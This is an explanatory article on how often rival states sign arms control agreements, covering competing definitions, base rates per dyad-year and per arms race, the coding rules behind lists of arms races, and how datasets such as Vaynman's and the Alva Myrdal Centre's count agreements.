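# How often rivals agree to limit arms: datasets, base rates and what they imply for AI agreements

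## What is being counted, and what "rare" can mean

Arms control is military cooperation between states that are enemies or could become enemies. Its best-known products are treaties such as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the battleships of the leading naval powers, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles of medium range. Political scientists who study such agreements commonly describe them as rare. Whether that is accurate depends on which documents count as arms control and what their number is compared with.

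### Why arming is a puzzle

*Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2025*, the yearly survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), puts world military spending in 2025 at $2,887 billion, or 2.5 per cent of global output, after eleven straight years of growth. Some of that money only keeps a state level with a rival. Suppose two rivals each spend 10 units a year on tanks and neither pulls ahead. If both cut their spending to 4, the balance between them stays the same and each has 6 units for something else.

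The argument also holds when one side would win the arms race. The likely loser could concede at the start roughly what the winner's extra tanks would later have forced it to give up, and both sides would save the price of the tanks. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, borrow this reasoning from theorists of war, who ask why states fight when they could negotiate the same result without the losses of fighting. They find arming more puzzling than war, because wars are infrequent while states everywhere arm, mostly without agreed limits.

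Coe and Vaynman argue that arms agreements are rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also show an enemy where to strike. Fear of secret cheating is not a sufficient explanation, they point out, because a state can prove its good conduct by letting inspectors in.

Some scholars and officials think a low count of arms agreements needs no special explanation. In *Enemies in Agreement*, a book on how adversaries design these agreements, Vaynman (2026) describes their view that states put security first and trust only superior strength or good defences, and that a treaty mostly records what the powerful already wanted to do. Coe and Vaynman answer one version of this view, the belief in nuclear superiority, by noting that a government that wants superiority should still want it at the lowest price. Their answer assumes that the weaker side will accept its inferiority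 in a written agreement. Japan did so in the 1920s, when it agreed to six tons of capital ships for every ten allowed to Britain or the United States, but it later abandoned the arrangement.

### What counts as arms control

The definition most scholars use comes from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. For them arms control takes in all military cooperation between potential enemies that serves to make war less likely, to restrain its scope and violence if it comes, and to lower the political and economic costs of being ready for it. They define it by its purposes, so its contents can vary a great deal. Vaynman lists what falls inside, and each item has a familiar example:

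- limits on the number of weapons, such as the battleship quotas of 1922;
- limits on types of weapon, such as the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972;
- limits on where forces may stand, such as the demilitarized zone in Korea;
- limits on use, such as the Geneva Protocol of 1925 against gas warfare;
- measures against accidental war or surprise attack, such as a hotline between two capitals or advance notice of large exercises.

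Arms control does not require anyone to own fewer weapons. *The Future of Arms Control*, an article in an operations research journal, says that by some measures the level of armament may not fall.

Other definitions from the same years would yield different lists. *Defining Arms Control* (2009), a post on Arms Control Wonk by Stimson Center co-founder Michael Krepon, collects several. Robert Bowie included any agreement among several powers to regulate some aspect of their military capability, even if they were not potential enemies. Donald Brennan thought of arms control as a cooperative approach to armament policy in general, which is hard to record as separate entries in a dataset. Henry Kissinger wanted arms control to keep retaliatory forces in equilibrium, so a coder using his definition would have to judge the strategic effect of every treaty before including it. Teaching material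 from the EUNPDC, the European Union's non-proliferation and disarmament consortium, states that no universal definition exists.

Anyone counting cases of arms control has to decide whether restraint by a single state qualifies. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Arms Race* treats unilateral arms control as a contradiction in terms. By that definition, President Nixon's 1969 decision to give up American biological weapons would not count, but the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention would.

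Limits that a victor imposes on a defeated enemy are harder to classify. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that states use arms control to pursue disarmament, stability or advantage, and he lists Rome's disarming of Carthage and the Treaty of Versailles's restrictions on Germany under advantage. Vaynman also counts Versailles. A researcher who wants to know how often rivals *choose* mutual restraint has good reason to leave it out, since Germany had little choice and the victors accepted no matching limit.

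Vaynman also requires the parties to write the rules down, so an *arms control agreement* is a written commitment between actual or potential enemies to limit weapons, forces or their use. This definition is somewhat narrower than Schelling and Halperin's. Theirs includes hotlines, which reduce the danger of war without limiting anything, and a list that uses it will be longer for that reason alone. The narrower definition also excludes rules that rivals observe without writing them down, which need a separate count.

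### The units

A *rivalry* is a lasting relationship in which two states treat each other as enemies and expect conflict. India and Pakistan have had one since 1947. An *arms race* is an abnormally fast, mutual military build-up by two or more competing states, such as the British and German build-up of battleships before 1914. A rivalry can last for decades without an arms race.

A *dyad* is a pair of states, such as France and Germany. A *dyad-year* is one pair observed for one year, so France and Germany from 1920 to 1929 make ten dyad-years. Conflict researchers usually give each dyad-year its own row and record whether the pair fought or signed an agreement that year. The dyads in Vaynman's data are nondirected, so India–Pakistan and Pakistan–India share a row for each year.

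The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of states. A set of *n* states forms *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or dyads, so the 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528, and each calendar year adds another 18,528 dyad-years. Similarly, a single treaty with 100 parties counts as an agreement in 4,950 dyads, although diplomats negotiated it only once.

A *base rate* is the share of comparable past cases in which an outcome occurred. If 5 of 20 past arms races had led to a written limit, the base rate would be 25 per cent. The *reference class* is the set of past cases a forecaster chooses as comparable to the new one. Someone asking whether two countries will limit their military drones might use every pair of rival countries from the past two centuries, or only rivals that were racing in aircraft. Both choices are defensible, and they will probably give different base rates.

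### Four meanings of "rare"

"Rare" can mean that states sign few arms control agreements per year. It can also mean few agreements per dyad-year, which adjusts for the number of pairs of states that could have signed, or few per arms race, which considers only the occasions when a limit would seem most useful. Or it can mean that little of the world's military spending goes to weapons under any limit.

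An invented example shows how much these meanings of "rare" can differ. A world of 40 states has 780 dyads, which makes 78,000 dyad-years over a century. Ten of the dyads are rivals for the whole century, which makes 1,000 rival dyad-years. The rivals run eight arms races and sign 12 two-party agreements, nine of them during six of the races. Each agreement lasts 15 years, and no dyad has two in force at once. Over the century the world spends 100,000 units on its militaries, including 2,000 on kinds of weapon that an agreement limited at the time.

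| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements per year | 12 ÷ 100 | about one every eight years |
| Agreements per dyad-year, all pairs | 12 ÷ 78,000 | about 0.015 per cent |
| Agreements per dyad-year, rivals only | 12 ÷ 1,000 | 1.2 per cent |
| Rival dyad-years with an agreement in force | 180 ÷ 1,000 | 18 per cent |
| Arms races that produced an agreement | 6 ÷ 8 | 75 per cent |
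| Military spending on limited weapons | 2,000 ÷ 100,000 | 2 per cent |

Every line describes the same record, but a reader who saw only the all-pairs line would conclude that states almost never limit arms, while one who saw only the line on races would conclude that they usually do.

The all-pairs figure is the least informative of the six. Most pairs of states, such as Bolivia and Mongolia, have no arms agreement because they have nothing to limit. Coe and Vaynman exclude such cases from their model by assuming a state that would arm without a deal, because they reason that otherwise no deal is needed. A fair test of their explanation would use only pairs in which at least one side would have armed against the other without a deal. Since nobody can observe that directly, rival dyads are a rough substitute. They probably include too many pairs, because some rivals are too poor or too preoccupied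 to build up in a given year.

Counting agreements per year raises a different difficulty, because an agreement is an event and arming is a continuing condition. States sign a treaty on one day but maintain armies every year, so comparing signings with years of military spending will make arming look overwhelmingly more common, whatever the treaties achieve. The invented world has only 12 signings, yet its rivals spend 18 per cent of their time under a limit. War is also an event, so Vaynman compares like with like when she finds arms control agreements "just somewhat more frequent than interstate war".

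Counting by arms race comes closest to answering what a policymaker facing a race would want to know. But it overstates how much rivals limit arms, because a race in which they limit one weapon counts the same as a race they stop altogether. Between the world wars, for example, the great powers agreed to limit capital ships but, as Coe and Vaynman describe, failed to agree on air or ground forces. The measure also understates success in one way, because it counts only races that occurred and so misses agreements that prevent a race from starting.

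The spending measure depends on which spending is counted, although it seems the most objective. By SIPRI's figures, the United States spent $954 billion in 2025 and Russia an estimated $190 billion, together about two-fifths of the world total. New START, the treaty that capped their deployed long-range nuclear weapons, was formally in force for all of that year, though Russia had suspended its participation. It expired in February 2026 with no successor (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026, *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*). If one counts the parties' whole budgets, about two-fifths of world military spending in 2025 was under a limit. If one counts only the money for the weapons the treaty named, the share is a small fraction of that, since most of both budgets paid for soldiers, aircraft, ships and munitions that New START did not limit. The narrower count better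 reflects what the treaty limited, but it requires budget details that governments often keep secret. SIPRI estimates that about 79 per cent of Russia's national defence budget for 2025 was classified.

### A claim without a count

Coe and Vaynman's article, published online in December 2019 and in print in 2020, calls arms control "exceedingly rare historically" but gives no count of agreements and no rate. It does estimate how much arming took place in the three contests it studies, which were over Iraq's weapons, among the great powers between the wars, and between the superpowers. Together they account for almost 40 per cent of all global arming in the past two centuries, calculated from a standard dataset of national military capabilities and adjusted for inflation. That figure indicates how much is at stake in those contests, but it doesn't measure how much of the spending escaped limits,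 because the interwar powers restricted their capital ships and the superpowers signed several treaties.

On a charitable reading, the claim concerns only "deals" as the formal model defines them, in which a state agrees not to arm. Full restraint of that kind may well be much scarcer than arms control in Schelling and Halperin's sense, and a long list of hotlines, test notifications and demilitarized strips would not count against the claim. But the paper does not use so strict a meaning throughout. Its conclusion describes a list of agreements that has grown over time, with most dating from the second half of the twentieth century.

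Lists of arms control agreements are now public. The Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, released the first version of its database in June 2024 and an enlarged one in June 2025, according to its *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. The database starts in 1817, and Tefera and colleagues used 128 of its agreements to draw lessons about military AI. Vaynman's dataset starts in 1713 and contains about 225 agreements. In the book she calls arms control "relatively rare", which is milder than the wording in her article with Coe.

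The Uppsala researchers use more than one denominator. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data* page charts both agreements by decade and the average number of commitments per country-year. When a state joins an old treaty, the average rises but the number of agreements doesn't. For a base rate, it matters more that Vaynman's data include the pairs of states and years with no agreement, as well as the treaties.

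## How arms races are identified and counted

To calculate how often arms races end in a limit on arms, researchers need a list of arms races. The political scientist Samuel Huntington named 13 in 1958, and a list from 2005 has 71. The lists differ so much in length because their compilers had different rules about who can race, how fast arms must grow and for how long.

Arms races are hard to identify partly because the definition includes a motive. Two states are racing when each builds up because of the other, but a table of military budgets shows only that both budgets grew. Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou, in a study of Greece and Turkey, note that quantitative researchers have largely moved to the term "mutual military buildups" for this reason. They reserve "arms race" for build-ups known to come from competition between the two sides. In their view, statistics can show a historian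 which years to examine, but only studying the states' decisions can establish that a race took place.

### From a definition to a list

A researcher who works from data first chooses whether to study all pairs of states, pairs of major powers, or only pairs that came into open dispute. The usual source is the Correlates of War Project, which lists the world's states since 1816. It also records every instance in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another, which it calls a militarized interstate dispute.

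The next step is to choose an indicator of arming. The project's National Material Capabilities data have six indicators. Two of them, military spending and the number of soldiers, measure arming directly. The other four describe a state's wider resources: its steel output, its energy use, and how many people live in the country and in its cities. Total expenditure does not show how much went to weapons rather than wages. Counting soldiers avoids currency problems but is misleading when a state replaces soldiers with machines.

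The researcher then sets a threshold for abnormal growth and a minimum number of years it must last. The threshold can be the same for every state or depend on each state's own past. The researcher also decides what counts as mutual growth, either by requiring each state to pass the threshold on its own or by combining the two growth rates into a single score.

It is also unsettled whether only rivals can race, and lists of rivalries differ. William Thompson's has 173 strategic rivalries since 1816, while Paul Diehl and Gary Goertz identify 290 pairs of rivals, according to the *CBM Dataset Manual*, a codebook for research on confidence-building measures. Thompson relies on evidence that decision makers regarded each other as enemies, and Diehl and Goertz rely on observed behaviour, above all frequent disputes. Nioutsikos and colleagues explain that researchers can replicate a list built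 from disputes but can't use it to explain why disputes occur, whereas a list built from perceptions can be used for that but is hard to reproduce. Thompson's approach is also useful for calculating a base rate of agreements because it includes pairs that expected war but managed their conflict without using force.

### Huntington's thirteen races

Huntington used no numerical threshold. Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, defined an arms race as "a progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions with conflicting purposes or mutual fears. The increase could be in quantity or in quality, but each side had to be responding to the other. He therefore excluded the growth of the United States Navy in the 1880s and 1890s, which apparently had nothing to do with any other power's fleet. He also rejected the idea of a "general" arms race among many powers, which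 he thought was either no race at all or the sum of several two-state antagonisms. His list, which he admitted might seem arbitrary in its choices and dates, is this:

| States | Kind | Years |
|---|---|---|
| France and England | naval | 1840–1866 |
| France and Germany | land | 1874–1894 |
| England against France and Russia | naval | 1884–1904 |
| Argentina and Chile | naval | 1890–1902 |
| England and Germany | naval | 1898–1912 |
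| France and Germany | land | 1911–1914 |
| England and United States | naval | 1916–1930 |
| Japan and United States | naval | 1916–1922 |
| France and Germany | land | 1934–1939 |
| Soviet Union and Germany | land | 1934–1941 |
| Germany and England | air | 1934–1939 |
| United States and Japan | naval | 1934–1941 |
| Soviet Union and United States | nuclear | from 1946 |

Seven of Huntington's 13 arms races were naval, and only the race between Argentina and Chile involved no great power. Huntington thought arms races were a product of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. He argued that eighteenth-century rulers sought power through territory, because land brought people for their armies, whereas industrial states could grow stronger at home by building weapons. He found no full arms races before 1789, only exceptional rivalries with some features of one. There is therefore no list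 of arms races to compare with the earliest agreements in Vaynman's dataset.

Huntington's list depends on his reading of history, and his definition does not settle every entry. Two of the naval races begin in 1916, during the First World War, although the definition requires peacetime. He divides the French–German contest into three races but counts the Soviet–American one as a single race. An editor added the columns on how the races ended, which appear in a 1987 reprint and attribute three endings to arms control.

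### Working back from disputes

In 1979 Michael Wallace used an index instead of historical judgement to test whether a serious dispute between major powers was more likely to become a war if the two had been racing beforehand. He fitted a smooth curve to each power's military spending over time, took its rate of increase before the dispute and multiplied the two powers' rates together. The score was meant to be high only when both were expanding fast, but multiplication can give a lopsided race the same score as an even one. If both powers increase their spending by 10 per cent a year, the score is 100, the same as when one increases its spending by 25 per cent and the other by 4 per cent.

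By this index, 28 of Wallace's 99 disputes followed an arms race, and 23 of those 28 became wars. These are counts of disputes, not races. Morrow (1989), in *A Twist of Truth*, pointed out that Wallace looked for races only before serious disputes and so would miss any race that never led to one. If two rivals race and then settle the matter by treaty before either threatens force, their race isn't in the data, so a base rate that used these cases as its denominator would leave out some of arms control's clearest successes.

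Wallace also split disputes among several states into pairs, so a war between three allied powers and two others becomes six wars where most people would count one.

Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, criticised both the coding and the index, then repeated the test on serious disputes among major powers from 1816 to 1970, without splitting disputes into pairs of states. He counted an arms race only if each side's average growth in military spending exceeded a set threshold over a set period before the dispute, so rapid growth on one side could no longer make up for slow growth on the other. Morrow reports that 12 disputes met this test and 3 of them became wars. Other accounts of the same result give 3 out of 13.

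In a 1987 dissertation at the University of Rochester, Mike Horn counted a state as racing only if its military spending grew faster before a dispute than it did on average from 1816 to 1980. Growth also had to be faster in the second half of the run-up than in the first. He took this test of acceleration from Lewis Fry Richardson, a pioneer of mathematical work on arms races, who separated stable races from those that keep speeding up. Horn concluded that arms races were considerably rarer than others had thought.

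Horn's results depended on whether he measured arms races over six years or twelve. Morrow reports that in a 1984 conference paper, Horn found that at most 9 of 15 six-year races ended in war, compared with 6 of 13 twelve-year races. In Horn's dissertation, however, more than half of the twelve-year races ended in war, while the six-year races had no significant link to war.

A long window can hide a short race. Suppose a state's budget grows by 2 per cent a year for nine years and then by 15 per cent a year for three. The twelve-year average is only 5.25 per cent, although the last three years may closely resemble France and Germany between 1911 and 1914. Half of Huntington's twelve finished races lasted less than twelve years. Horn's long-run average also depends on where the data stop. If a state's spending grows quickly after 1980, a researcher with newer data will calculate a higher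 average, and some of the state's earlier races may no longer qualify.

### Starting from rivalries

Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, argued that the earlier studies could not distinguish races that provoke war from races that deter it. Those studies started from disputes, so they would miss any race that made both sides cautious enough to avoid one. Gibler and his colleagues looked for races within strategic rivalries instead.

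Their list is the one with 71 races, and peacesciencer's *Conventional Arms Races During Periods of Rivalry*, part of a software package for conflict research, reproduces it with a start and end year for each. A teaching dataset called *Mutual Military Build-Ups and War* largely follows the same procedure, and its documentation sets out the rule:

- the two states must be rivals;
- each must be increasing its military expenditure or its military personnel;
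- the increase must be eight per cent or more from the previous year;
- it must last at least three years;
- historical evidence must largely support the view that the build-up was directed at the rival and was not a coincidence or the result of other priorities.

Applying the last condition takes judgement, and the compiler of the teaching dataset disagreed with several of the 2005 entries. The compiler removed a race between China and Japan from 1940 to 1944, treating their military growth as wartime mobilization because the two were at war throughout. The compiler also removed a race between Ethiopia and Somalia in the 1970s because newer data showed Somalia mobilizing in only one year, 1974, and extended the race between Spain and Morocco in the early 1970s by a year because Spain kept mobilizing through 1975.

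Toby Rider returned to the subject in 2011 with Michael Findley and Diehl, in a study that again examined arms races within rivalries, this time from 1816 to 2000. According to Nioutsikos and colleagues, this line of research as a whole finds that arms races play a secondary but still important role in bringing rivals to war.

The list of 71 races and Huntington's list of 13 count different things. Huntington counts contests, some of which lasted decades, while the eight per cent rule picks out bursts of growth in military spending. A state that raised its military spending by 8 per cent every year for 40 years would end up spending almost 22 times as much as at the start, which hardly any state could do. A contest as long as the Soviet–American one can therefore enter a list based on the rule only as one or more short episodes, or not at all. Dividing the number of agreements by 13 gives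 a rate per contest, while dividing it by 71 gives a rate per burst of growth.

### One pair of budgets under several rules

An invented pair of rivals, A and B, shows how much identifying an arms race depends on the details of the method. The figures show each rival's military spending, in any unit, and its growth from the previous year.

| Year | A's spending | A's growth | B's spending | B's growth |
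|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – | 50 | – |
| 2 | 109 | 9.0% | 55 | 10.0% |
| 3 | 118 | 8.3% | 60 | 9.1% |
| 4 | 128 | 8.5% | 66 | 10.0% |
| 5 | 132 | 3.1% | 68 | 3.0% |

Both states' budgets grow by more than 8 per cent in years 2, 3 and 4, so this counts as an arms race under the rule of 8 per cent growth for three years. It would not count with a 9 per cent threshold, because A's growth falls short in years 3 and 4. Nor would it count if the rule required four years of growth, because both budgets level off in year 5.

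A small correction to the data has the same effect. Suppose a historian finds that A spent 117 in year 3 instead of 118. A's growth that year drops to 7.3 per cent, which breaks its run of three qualifying years. A revision of less than one per cent to a single budget has therefore removed an arms race from the count. If A's army had grown by 8 per cent in each of those years, however, the pair would still qualify, because growth in either personnel or spending is enough.

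A rule that averages growth over the period, as Diehl's did, is less sensitive to small changes in the figures. A's spending still rises from 100 to 128 in three years, about 8.6 per cent a year, whether A spent 117 or 118 on the way. Horn's test of acceleration, applied to these few years, would reject even the original figures, because A's growth slows from an average of 8.6 per cent over the first two increases to 5.8 per cent over the last two.

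None of these rules is obviously wrong. The 8 per cent threshold has no special meaning in the theory of arms races, so a list that uses it should come with a second list at, say, 6 or 10 per cent.

### What coding did to the link with war

The disagreement over Wallace's result is useful here because the scholars studied much the same history. The table shows the share of disputes that became wars, with and without an arms race beforehand.

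| Coding | After a race | No race |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, using Diehl's measure | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| *Mutual Military Build-Ups and War* | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Wallace counts 26 wars and Diehl counts 12, probably largely because Wallace divided the world wars into many pairs of countries. War is about 19 times as likely with an arms race as without one in Wallace's data, but less than twice as likely in Diehl's. With so few cases, the difference Diehl found could easily be due to chance.

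Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the matter by testing the competing measures on the competing sets of disputes. She found a positive and significant link between arming and war in every combination, and removing the controversial pairs from the world wars did not change this much. Her row in the table shows one of these tests, on all militarized disputes between major states. The last row uses newer data on confrontations between strategic rivals and counts a confrontation as a war if it caused at least 1,000 deaths. The two estimates agree fairly well, given how different the cases are, and both are far below Wallace's.

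Sample also introduced a time lag and found that many of the disputes Wallace and Diehl had both coded as races without a war involved states that fought each other within five years. Whether a race "led to war" therefore depends partly on how many years the researcher allows for a war to follow. The same applies to treaties. A race that produces an agreement four years after the last surge in spending counts as a success under a five-year limit but as a failure under a three-year one.

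### Where the figures mislead

In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) answered Sample by calling for research that relies less on spending data and gives more attention to minor powers.

Inflation is the most obvious reason to be wary of spending figures. If the figures for A and B are in current prices and inflation is only 3 per cent a year, none of their real increases reaches 7 per cent, so they no longer count as being in a race. Exchange rates can make a race appear in the data or disappear from it. If the dollar loses 10 per cent of its value each year for three years, a dataset that converts every budget into dollars will show 11 per cent annual growth in a budget that has not changed at home. Requiring both rivals to pass the threshold does not prevent this error, because the conversion raises both budgets at once.

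Filling in missing years of spending data can also change which states count as racing. If a state spent 100 in one year and 121 two years later, a researcher may fill the gap with 110 and find 10 per cent growth in both years. The true middle figure might have been 102, with growth of 2 per cent followed by almost 19 per cent. Under a rule that requires rapid growth in consecutive years, the state could qualify with the estimate but not with the true figure.

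Recovery after a war can look like an arms race because the rules measure growth but not level. If an army's budget falls from 100 to 40 when the war ends and then climbs back to 55 in three years, it has grown by about 11 per cent a year but is still far below its old level. Small forces cause a similar problem, which matters more when the data include minor powers, because an army of 10,000 needs only 800 more soldiers to grow by 8 per cent.

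Nioutsikos and colleagues try to account for ordinary growth by estimating "subsistence spending", which is what a state would spend on arms anyway at a given level of hostility. They divide Greek-Turkish history since 1828 into periods, classing 1866 to 1925 as a severe rivalry, for example, and 1934 to 1957 as a "negative peace". They calculate each state's average yearly change in spending for each period, then look for years in which both states exceeded their own average. They say the method finds build-ups that earlier codings missed.

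This method probably also counts some coincidences as arms races. Unless growth is perfectly even, some years are always above average. If two unrelated states each exceed their average in half of all years, both will exceed it in the same year about a quarter of the time. The three scholars treat their results as a first stage, after which historians must check each case for motive.

Earlier codings of the same two countries differ sharply. One group of researchers found mutual build-ups in 1934–1936 and 1975–1978 and considered only the later one a possible arms race. Another group found no mutual build-up in the pair's entire history, which includes four wars.

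Build-ups aimed at a third state are harder to correct for. If India enlarges its forces because of China, and Pakistan enlarges its own because of India, a rule based on growth would still record a race between India and Pakistan. Economists have tried to address this with models descended from Richardson's, which estimate how much one state's spending responds to the other's. A review of a decade of such work on Greece and Turkey found signs of a race from 1960 to the mid-1980s and evidence that Greece was reacting to Turkish spending. If Turkey was not also reacting to Greece, perhaps because it had other enemies to consider, it is doubtful that the two were in a race.

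Spending totals are least reliable for identifying arms races when states compete on the quality of their weapons. After the Greek navy defeated the Ottoman one in the First Balkan War, the Ottomans contracted for two dreadnoughts, the most powerful battleships of the day. Greece ordered its own, but they would arrive later, and the prime minister, Eleftherios Venizelos, began to explore a preventive war with his chief of staff. The First World War broke out first, and Britain took the Ottoman ships for its own fleet. This was an arms race by any historical standard, yet Nioutsikos and colleagues judge that quantitative analysis would capture only part of it. They use military spending per soldier as a rough substitute for quality, which they admit is imperfect. A state that keeps its budget constant and dismisses a fifth of its troops will show a 25 per cent rise in spending per soldier,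 even if its weapons are no better.

Researchers can also identify arms races by counting weapons instead of comparing military budgets. In *War to War to War*, Rattinger writes that enemies in the Middle East had fairly good information about each other's hardware, so budgets mattered less to how they perceived the threat. Some races there show up only when the data are separated by military service and weapon type, as with the missile boats that Israel and Syria acquired between 1967 and 1973. An earlier study tracked only combat aircraft, on the assumption that rivals race in whichever weapon is dominant, so it would have missed the boats.

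Newer data make such work easier for weapons used on land and in the air. *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) records when every state adopted each of 29 arms technologies between 1816 and 2023. The technologies fall into seven groups: small arms, machine guns, artillery, tanks, aircraft, helicopters and armed drones. The data exclude warships and nuclear weapons, which were central to eight of Huntington's 13 races.

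## How concluded agreements are collected and coded

Lists of arms control agreements differ in length for much the same reasons as lists of arms races. Vaynman's Adversarial Agreements Dataset has about 225 agreements, and the Alva Myrdal Centre's database, AMC Data, has 128. Most of the gap probably comes from what the compilers accept as an agreement, and from whether they count a treaty and its later protocols once or several times. Vaynman's list also starts a century earlier, but that can hardly explain a gap this large.

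A dataset's starting year can depend on whether it counts one-sided limits. Vaynman discusses the 1713 Treaty of Utrecht, which placed a one-sided obligation on France to demolish the fortifications of Dunkirk. A researcher who requires mutual restraint has a reason to start a century later than Vaynman, with the 1817 agreement that limited Britain and the United States equally to a few small warships each on the Great Lakes.

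### What each compiler collected

Vaynman's rule requires written restraint between actual or potential adversaries, but she applies it broadly. She counts political and military agreements as well as full treaties, and includes agreements imposed on a weaker party. She also includes agreements between parties on good terms, because allies can become enemies. In describing her sources, she mentions Jozef Goldblat, who wrote standard guides to arms control treaties, and existing data on alliances. Her 2014 Harvard doctoral dissertation used an earlier version of the dataset, covering 1816 to 2007.

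The Alva Myrdal Centre's team works under Magnus Öberg, who also directs the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a long-running source of data on armed conflicts. The team's first release had separate datasets for agreements, the weapons and facilities they cover, the mechanisms that verify compliance, and the links between agreements. Version 2 consists of six linked datasets, according to *Signed but Not Sealed* (Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues, 2026), which uses it to study treaties that states sign but don't ratify.

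AMC Data covers a wide range of agreements. It includes the 2015 Iran nuclear deal (the JCPOA), which negotiators designed as a political agreement so that the United States Senate would not have to ratify it. It also includes the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapon sales but doesn't limit how many weapons a state may own.

*Arms control agreements*, a University of Rochester thesis, covers 1816 to 1987 and divides treaties into "war" treaties, which set humanitarian rules for fighting, and "peace" treaties, which control the level and quality of armaments. It compares military spending and serious disputes before and after each type.

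In his Leiden University doctoral dissertation, *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, Lippert (2025) studies whether agreements work. He covers only Europe and conventional weapons, leaving out nuclear, chemical and biological ones. In *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, Lippert (2024) compared agreements using conditions such as national limits, demilitarization and great-power involvement. He warns that success is complicated to judge because several criteria apply and the context matters.

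Bernauer, Kamis and Kasten, at the University of Tübingen, collected data on confidence-building measures such as hotlines and advance notice of military exercises. Their *CBM Dataset Manual* includes a list of rivalries, and their sample consists of pairs of rivals after the Second World War. The other compilers started with treaties. Because this dataset starts with rivals, it should also include pairs that never adopted any measure.

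| List | Period and sources | What qualifies | Unit | Main variables | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaynman: about 225 agreements | From 1713; treaty guides, alliance data | Written restraint between actual or potential adversaries, including imposed terms | Agreement; pair of states in a year | Parties, provisions for sharing information, domestic upheaval | Appendix on the publisher's website |
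| AMC Data: 128 agreements | 1817–2021 | Arms control and disarmament agreements, including political ones | Agreement; verification mechanism | Weapons, facilities, participation, verification, links between agreements | Searchable online, with a codebook |
| *Arms control agreements* | 1816–1987 | Humanitarian rules of war; limits on armaments | Treaty | Type of treaty, military spending, serious disputes | Abstract in a US government catalogue |
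| Lippert | Europe | Conventional arms control between adversaries | Agreement | Success and its conditions | University repository; online tables |
| *CBM Dataset Manual* | After 1945; list of rivalries | Confidence-building measures | Pair of rivals | Single and aggregated measures | Manual and data for download |

Barbara Koremenos's Continent of International Law project (COIL) draws a random sample of treaties on many subjects from the United Nations' published collection. This works for estimating how many treaties contain, say, a clause on disputes, but it doesn't provide a full list of arms control agreements. It also misses political deals that nobody registered with the UN. Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* records every arms control agreement that states have proposed since 1945, whether or not it was signed.

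### Decisions that change the total

At least ten imposed treaties qualify under Vaynman's rule. After the First World War, the victors wrote limits on armed forces into separate treaties with Germany, Austria, Hungary, Bulgaria and the Ottoman Empire. In 1947 the victors of the Second World War did the same to Italy, Romania, Hungary, Bulgaria and Finland. Ten is less than 5 per cent of her total, but leaving these treaties out has a much greater effect on the history of inspections because it excludes the Treaty of Versailles. According to RDA's *Review of the provisions and effectiveness of selected arms control agreements, 1812-1939*, a technical report, Versailles was the first agreement to combine numerical limits with a formal mechanism for carrying them out, including unrestricted on-site inspections.

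To code agreements that create demilitarized zones, researchers must decide how much of a document has to concern arms. Most of the 440 articles of Versailles deal with borders, reparations and other matters. The Korean armistice of 1953 created a demilitarized zone, but its main purpose was to stop the fighting. The 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, one of Vaynman's case studies, restricts the forces Egypt may keep in Sinai. If a single clause on arms is enough, many ceasefires with a buffer strip will qualify, as will old border treaties that forbade fortresses, but hardly any of these will count if arms must be the main subject. Vaynman's list includes both demilitarized zones and treaties that end wars, which may account for a good part of its greater length.

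Vaynman's total also includes agreements that limit no weapons. In the 1999 Lahore Declaration and its accompanying memorandum, India and Pakistan promised to warn each other of missile tests but did not limit their missiles. The total of 225 is therefore higher than the number of times states have agreed to limit arms.

The Rochester thesis gives a good reason to record humanitarian rules, including bans, separately from limits on the size of forces. Its abstract reports that military spending tends to fall shortly before a "peace" treaty and rise shortly before a "war" treaty, so states tend to write rules for humane fighting while they are arming. After either type, spending was restrained for about three years and then began to build up again. The treaties may not have caused that restraint, since a government that already meant to spend less would also be readier to sign.

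Many of the states whose rivalries matter most have not joined the more recent humanitarian bans. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both the Ottawa Treaty of 1997, which bans anti-personnel landmines, and the later Convention on Cluster Munitions. Each ban counts as one agreement in a list, even though none of these three states accepted its limits.

AMC Data also includes preventive treaties, such as the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the Seabed Treaty of 1971, which keep certain weapons out of places where states had barely begun to put them. These treaties show little about how rivals end an existing build-up, though some may have prevented one.

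Protocols and renewals can inflate the total number of agreements without adding any new restraint. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons of 1980 has five protocols, and the parties later amended one of them, so a coder could enter one agreement, six or seven. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in 1963 and signed further agreements to improve it in 1971 and 1984, which could count as one agreement or three. It is probably best to give every document its own entry and link the related ones, so that users can count either way. The Alva Myrdal Centre's dataset of associations between agreements seems to serve this purpose.

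### Three agreements under two rules

The table applies Vaynman's rule and the Rochester thesis's rule, as each is worded, to three agreements. The compilers' own entries may differ.

| Agreement | Vaynman's rule | Rochester thesis's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty of Versailles, 1919 | Included: written restraint, though imposed | Included as a "peace" treaty: it caps the German army at 100,000 |
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Included: the parties renounce gas warfare against each other | Included as a "war" treaty: it sets a rule for fighting |
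| US–Soviet hotline, 1963 | Included: it reduces the danger of accidental war | Excluded: it neither limits arms nor sets rules for fighting |

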